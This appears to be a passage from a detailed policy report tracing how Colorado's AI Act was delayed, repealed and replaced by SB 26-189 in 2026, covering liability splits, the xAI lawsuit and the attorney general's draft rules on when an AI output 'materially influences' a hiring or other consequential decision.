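Baisley's repeal bill was close to what Chamber of Progress had asked of the task force. The rejected job applicant could still have brought a discrimination claim, but the Act would no longer have required the employer to reveal that a tool had scored the résumé. After the committee killed the bill, Baisley tried on the Senate floor to replace all of SB25B-004 with similar text. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB004_L.027* (2025) gave this text the title "Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026". The attempt failed, as did another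 on August 24.

SB25B-004 would have replaced the duty of care and impact assessments with wider disclosure. It covered systems that merely "assist" or "inform" a human decision, which would have avoided most arguments about the meaning of "substantial factor". Deployers would have had to explain decisions and let people correct their data. An early version also required deployers to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision, but Rodriguez removed that requirement during the negotiations.

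The task force's members split much as before at the committee hearing on August 21. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025), Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, while Saunders, Nordmark and the governor's technology office asked for amendments. The committee advanced the bill 4–3, with Baisley voting no.

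### Who should pay for discrimination?

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) originally made developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that resulted from the deployer's use of the developer's system. This means each party can be responsible for the full amount, and the parties have to settle their shares between themselves. If using the résumé tool had violated disability law, the software firm might have had to pay all the damages, even if the employer had chosen to reject everyone who scored below 60.

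That was industry's main objection. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) notes that developers do not deal directly with the people whom the decisions affect. But a law that holds only the employer responsible gives the developer less reason to fix the tool. Rodriguez wanted Colorado to be the first state whose AI rules "result in liability for these systems when they cause harm".

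The bill at first included safe harbors, which protected businesses from shared liability in some circumstances. On August 24, leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal that would simplify the disclosures, keep the right to correct data and change how developers and deployers shared liability. But Simon reports in *Colorado’s AI Act* that Rodriguez removed the safe harbors during the Senate debate. A safe harbor for developers that had tested their tools and warned customers about misuse could have answered the best argument against shared liability. Without a safe harbor, even careful developers had good reason to oppose the bill.

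By Monday morning the deal was falling apart. Rodriguez told the Senate that businesses, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Businesses that only buy AI had a reason to support the bill, since developers would have shared their costs, but the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which represents many of them, called the liability provision "harmful". Its president, Loren Furman, also a task force member, argued that Colorado would have been the only state with such a system. Rodriguez offered to withdraw the provision, according to Simon, but it was too late to save the bill.

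More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites. The Colorado Sun (2025) described shouting in the halls outside both chambers.

### From February 1 to June 30

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced the text of SB25B-004 with the existing Act, changing "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" throughout but leaving every duty the same. The bill kept its original title, which included the words "increase transparency for algorithmic systems".

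Legislators had disagreed about the new effective date. On August 22, Titone proposed May 1, 2026 for the rival House bill, and the committee rejected it 3–8. The next regular session was due to run from January 14 to mid-May, so both May 1 and her earlier choice of April 14 would have brought the Act into force while legislators could still amend it. The June 30 date gave them the whole session to negotiate before any company had to comply. The House voted for October 1 before accepting the Senate's date, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

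Titone took her name off the bill and urged colleagues to vote against it. Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the Act, became a cosponsor. The House passed the delay 48–14 on August 26, and the Senate gave final approval 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that all three senators and all but two of the representatives who voted no were Democrats. Polis signed the bill on August 28.

### Time to repair the Act, or time to weaken it?

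Supporters of the delay thought that the Act was unworkable and that a rushed rewrite would be worse. Carter asked for "breathing room". Organizations of school boards and school executives, which would have been deployers, said they could not afford to comply by February. Senator Jeff Bridges said he had seen more progress in two and a half days of talks than in the previous two and a half years.

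TechFreedom, NetChoice and other free-market and industry organizations also cited the task force when they asked on August 21 for a pause until August 2027. TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025) said that "Task Force findings confirm the need" and that the task force's report had highlighted consensus on streamlining assessments. The first claim is fair, because the task force did want clearer definitions and more negotiation. The second overstates the report, which listed the timing of assessments among the issues its members had yet to resolve. The task force also had not recommended any particular delay.

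Public interest groups thought waiting would reward companies for refusing to compromise. Consumer Reports pointed out that businesses would already have had nearly two years to prepare by February 2026, and accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of moving "the goalposts" while lobbying Congress for a ten-year block on state AI laws. Each delay also made it easier for companies to reject a compromise they disliked, because they could do so without having to comply with the original Act.

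Simon disagreed that industry had won, since the Act had survived four bills and a large lobbying campaign with all its duties intact, and its sponsors had offered a delay of about three months. He was right that the duties had survived, but he expected the Act to keep withstanding such pressure. Titone's warning in May 2025 proved more accurate, as the legislature repealed the Act in May 2026, about six weeks before the new effective date.

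## How did the 2026 law answer the questions the task force left open?

The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act began with private talks. In October 2025, two months after the special session, Governor Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Working Group, which released a draft law in March 2026. Rodriguez then sponsored SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14. The law settled many of the task force's disputes, but it left the attorney general to decide much of the most important one, which systems the law covers.

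### The governor's working group

Five elected leaders had chosen most of the task force's members, and the task force had met in public and posted its handouts and drafts online. Polis chose the working group himself, and it met in private, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The two sides were much the same as before, with business and technology groups often opposing civil rights and labor groups. At least one organization, the Colorado Technology Association, took part in both bodies. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, had sat on the task force, and ArcaMax lists the association among the working group's participants.

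The secrecy may have helped because members could offer a concession without first defending it in public. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell who gave up what.

The task force had written no statutory language, but the working group's draft of March 17, 2026 was a full replacement for the Act, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). The August 2025 bill had failed over liability, and StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework* reports that the new draft concentrated on how to divide responsibility when something goes wrong and how companies must disclose their use of AI.

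The policy group's members accepted the draft as a basis for a bill but left the wording open. Polis announced this as a "unanimous agreement", quoted in KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), which was a generous description. Nearly every participant also voted for "targeted revisions", ArcaMax reported, and they did not necessarily want the same ones. More than a month after the announcement, StateScoop noted that legislators had not introduced a bill based on the draft, although their session ended in mid-May.

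### The xAI lawsuit and the halt to enforcement

On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) summarizes xAI's case. The company argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred. It also brought claims under due process, equal protection, and the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state can burden interstate trade.

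The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. Its intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order sets out a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate claimed that the Act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

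Enforcement stopped in late April, but accounts differ on how. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* describes the halt as Attorney General Weiser's decision not to enforce the original law that summer. Jenner & Block refer to an agreement not to enforce it against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributes the halt to a judge's order.

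The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting an enforcement action or investigation against xAI or anyone else. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued it on April 27 at the joint request of Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department. The order covers the 2024 Act and any replacement the legislature enacted in its 2026 session, including SB 26-189. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues, within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. Chung did not rule on whether the Act was constitutional.

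The legislature passed SB 26-189 before the Colorado AI Act's start date of June 30, 2026, but its repeal of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and no clause postponed the old duties until then. Read literally, the Act has therefore been in force since June 30. In August the attorney general's office still cited a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as a source of its authority, which fits that reading. This had little practical effect because only Weiser could enforce the Act, and the court order barred him from doing so.

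### The disputes, item by item

Three of the four lawmakers from the task force sponsored the new law. Baisley had tried to repeal the Act, and Titone had fought to keep its deadline. The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* with the 2024 Act. Its first seven rows cover the issues on which the task force reported "firm disagreement". "Closer to" means closer to what a camp wanted in 2024.

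| Issue | 2024 rule | 2026 rule | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor | The AI output assists in a decision and is capable of altering the outcome | "Materially influence": the output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome | Neither; much depends on the attorney general's rules |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination | None | Neither; industry wanted it narrower, public interest groups wanted a stricter ban |
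| Small deployers | Those with fewer than 50 employees could skip risk programs, impact assessments and website statements, on conditions | No exemption by size, but no deployer has those duties | Neither |
| Opportunity to cure | None after a warning; a defense for businesses that found and fixed a violation themselves | 60 days after a notice, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; optional for knowing or repeated violations; ends in 2030 | Industry groups, which had asked for 90 days |
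| Trade secrets | A business could withhold them but had to tell consumers | A business can withhold them, and legally protected information, but must say so | Neither; this largely keeps the 2024 compromise |
| Appeal | An appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Public interest groups |
| Attorney general's rules and start date | Optional rules; February 1, 2026, later June 30 | Compulsory rules on explanations and consumer rights, optional rules on the rest; January 1, 2027 | Industry groups on the date, but not on the rules |
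| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact, on a protected ground, from using an AI system | No definition; existing discrimination law applies | Industry groups |
| Consequential decision | A material legal or similarly significant effect in any of eight fields | Access, eligibility, selection or pay in seven fields; prices and terms only if they are likely to restrict access; many exclusions | Both wanted more detail; the exclusions favor industry |
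| Impact assessment | Every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None; deployers keep compliance records for three years | Neither; the task force had discussed timing and triggers |

Businesses gained more than a count of the rows suggests, because the duty of care and impact assessments were the core of the 2024 Act. Neither of the packages that the task force received in December 2024 proposed abolishing them. Chamber of Progress came closest by arguing for reliance on existing civil rights law. However, both of Rodriguez's 2025 bills had already dropped the duty of care, and public interest groups disliked the presumption attached to it. The 2026 law has no such presumption, and compliance with the law is not a defense against a discrimination claim or any other claim.

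Developers also no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general. They must describe a tool's known risks and limitations to deployers, which is the standard industry requested in 2024. Because this duty covers only what developers already know, they have little reason to test for other problems.

Public interest groups did better on human review, which the new law keeps despite industry's objections. The reviewer must have the training to conduct the review and the authority to overturn the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and may not simply default to the system's output. But the law requires review only where it is "commercially reasonable", a looser condition than the original act's "technically feasible". An employer with thousands of rejected applicants could almost always arrange human reviews, but it could argue that they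 would cost too much.

The opportunity to cure expires on January 1, 2030, along with the rest of the section that contains it. That section also requires the attorney general to report to legislators every year from January 2028 on enforcement actions and cure periods, so legislators can expect two reports before the opportunity to cure ends.

The law's definition of "consequential decision" addresses several complaints from 2024 and 2025. It excludes legal services, advertising, routine scheduling and fraud prevention. The fraud prevention exclusion addresses the bankers' objection from May 2025. The employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which probably excludes many independent contractors. Most insurers and health care organizations have their own rules or exemptions, although the law still covers health care organizations when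 they hire. Lenders did not get the full exemption they wanted, and a federal credit notice counts only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

The law also settles whether a business that modifies a tool becomes a developer, a question the task force had hoped would become irrelevant. The test is now whether the modification materially changes the tool's intended, documented or contracted use. An employer that retrained a résumé tool on its own data, for its own hiring, would probably remain only a deployer.

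### Who pays for discrimination now?

SB 26-189 divides fault between developers and deployers according to each one's responsibility, whereas the August 2025 bill proposed joint liability. A developer shares liability only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The law creates no new joint liability but keeps any that exists under other laws.

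The law also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. Without that rule, a large software firm could have used its standard contract to pass its share of the liability to a small employer. A developer that supplied the required documents can still use such a term to protect itself from liability for uses it never intended, and both parties can buy insurance.

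This compromise meets industry's main objection from August 2025 while giving developers a reason to fix discriminatory tools. But it works only if someone brings a claim. The 2026 law creates no new right to sue, which the coalition had asked for in 2024, so a person must use existing discrimination law and gather enough evidence to show what went wrong.

The new law gives the job applicant with the score of 58 less protection before the decision than the 2024 Act did, and a mix of rights and limits afterward. The employer can satisfy the advance notice requirement with a prominent link near the application form, and the notice need not describe the tool. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain the tool's part in the decision, how to request more information and what rights the applicant has. The applicant can correct the wrong dates of a previous job and ask for human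 review, but cannot demand that the employer correct the score itself. The statute does not expressly require the employer to give its principal reasons, as the 2024 Act did. It also does not require anyone to check in advance whether the tool marks down career gaps. If the applicant sues for disability discrimination and wins, a court can divide the fault between the employer and the software firm.

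### Two tests for "materially influence"

The attorney general's office collected informal comments until July 13 and published draft rules on August 11, along with rules for a new chatbot law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two tests for whether an AI output materially influences a decision.

- **Standard 1** would exclude an output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output could count even if other factors mattered more.
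- **Standard 2** would exclude an output that was not a "substantial factor". An output might not count if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

Standard 2 revived the phrase that had divided the task force but gave it a narrower meaning. An output would have to carry significant weight compared with the other evidence, which brings the test closer to the one in New York City's hiring law.

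Both standards presume that a score counts if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen applicants, and it is consistent with the outcome, unless the employer shows otherwise. If the recruiter saw the score of 58 but also read the whole résumé and independently judged it weak, that could be enough under Standard 2 to take the decision outside the law. Under Standard 1, the employer would have a stronger case if the recruiter had recorded that judgment before seeing the score. If the recruiter never opened résumés that scored below 60, the employer would have little to rely on under either standard. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that the choice of standard would decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

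The presumption improves on New York's law because the employer has to produce the evidence. But the employer has to do so only once someone questions its judgment, so the self-exemption problem that public interest groups described to the task force remains.

### From the August draft to the October hearing

The draft rules would give rejected applicants more information than the statute expressly requires. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the employer to state the principal reasons for the rejection specifically, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If a score was one of those reasons, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. A developer that withheld a trade secret would have to cite its legal authority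 and provide a substitute that met the law's requirements.

The department also asked whether developers should have to disclose their test results or admit that they had done no testing. Such a rule would not require testing, but it would reduce the advantage of not looking for risks.

On October 6 the department issued a revised draft, which adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to much of the rest of the draft. The Chamber wanted to remove the part of the presumption that depends on whether the output and the outcome agree. It argued that agreement does not show that the tool influenced the reviewer, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often reach the same conclusion. The argument is logically correct,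 but without a presumption the attorney general would have to work out from outside how the decision was made.

The Chamber also opposed a rule requiring deployers to name the sources of their data, including individual data brokers, schools and employers. It thought categories of source should be enough. The statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, which weakens that argument, although deployers could find it very hard to trace every supplier's own suppliers. Another objection was that giving people their scores on request could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters.

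The statute's conditions for human review include a duty to consider primary evidence. Crenshaw omitted this and other conditions when writing that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision.

The Chamber's most practical complaint was that businesses would have too little time to comply. The draft kept the start date of January 1, 2027, and the final rules would come only shortly before then. The department promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise does not bind its later decisions. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, or for a grace period or staggered deadlines. Technology, banking and other business groups made similar demands at the hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

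The privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments the same day. The groups called the rules a positive step but thought deployers could use several provisions to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

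No final rules had been reported by early December 2026. Weiser must adopt the mandatory rules by January 1, 2027. The statute does not make the law's start conditional on his finishing them, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says it does. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated January 1 as the compliance deadline.

The lawsuit's timing depended on the same rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that enforcement was still halted and that xAI's 28 days to file would not start until Weiser adopted the final rules. If he adopts them on December 31, xAI will have until January 28, 2027, and the court will then need time to decide. xAI may also have to amend its complaint, because the new law omits the algorithmic discrimination rules that the complaint challenged.

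Businesses therefore already have a grace period of unknown length. The new duties begin on January 1, but unless the court changes its order, no one will be able to enforce them then, and Weiser will not be able to pursue violations from the grace period after it ends. The order binds only Weiser, so applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new rules on dividing fault will apply to decisions made on or after January 1.
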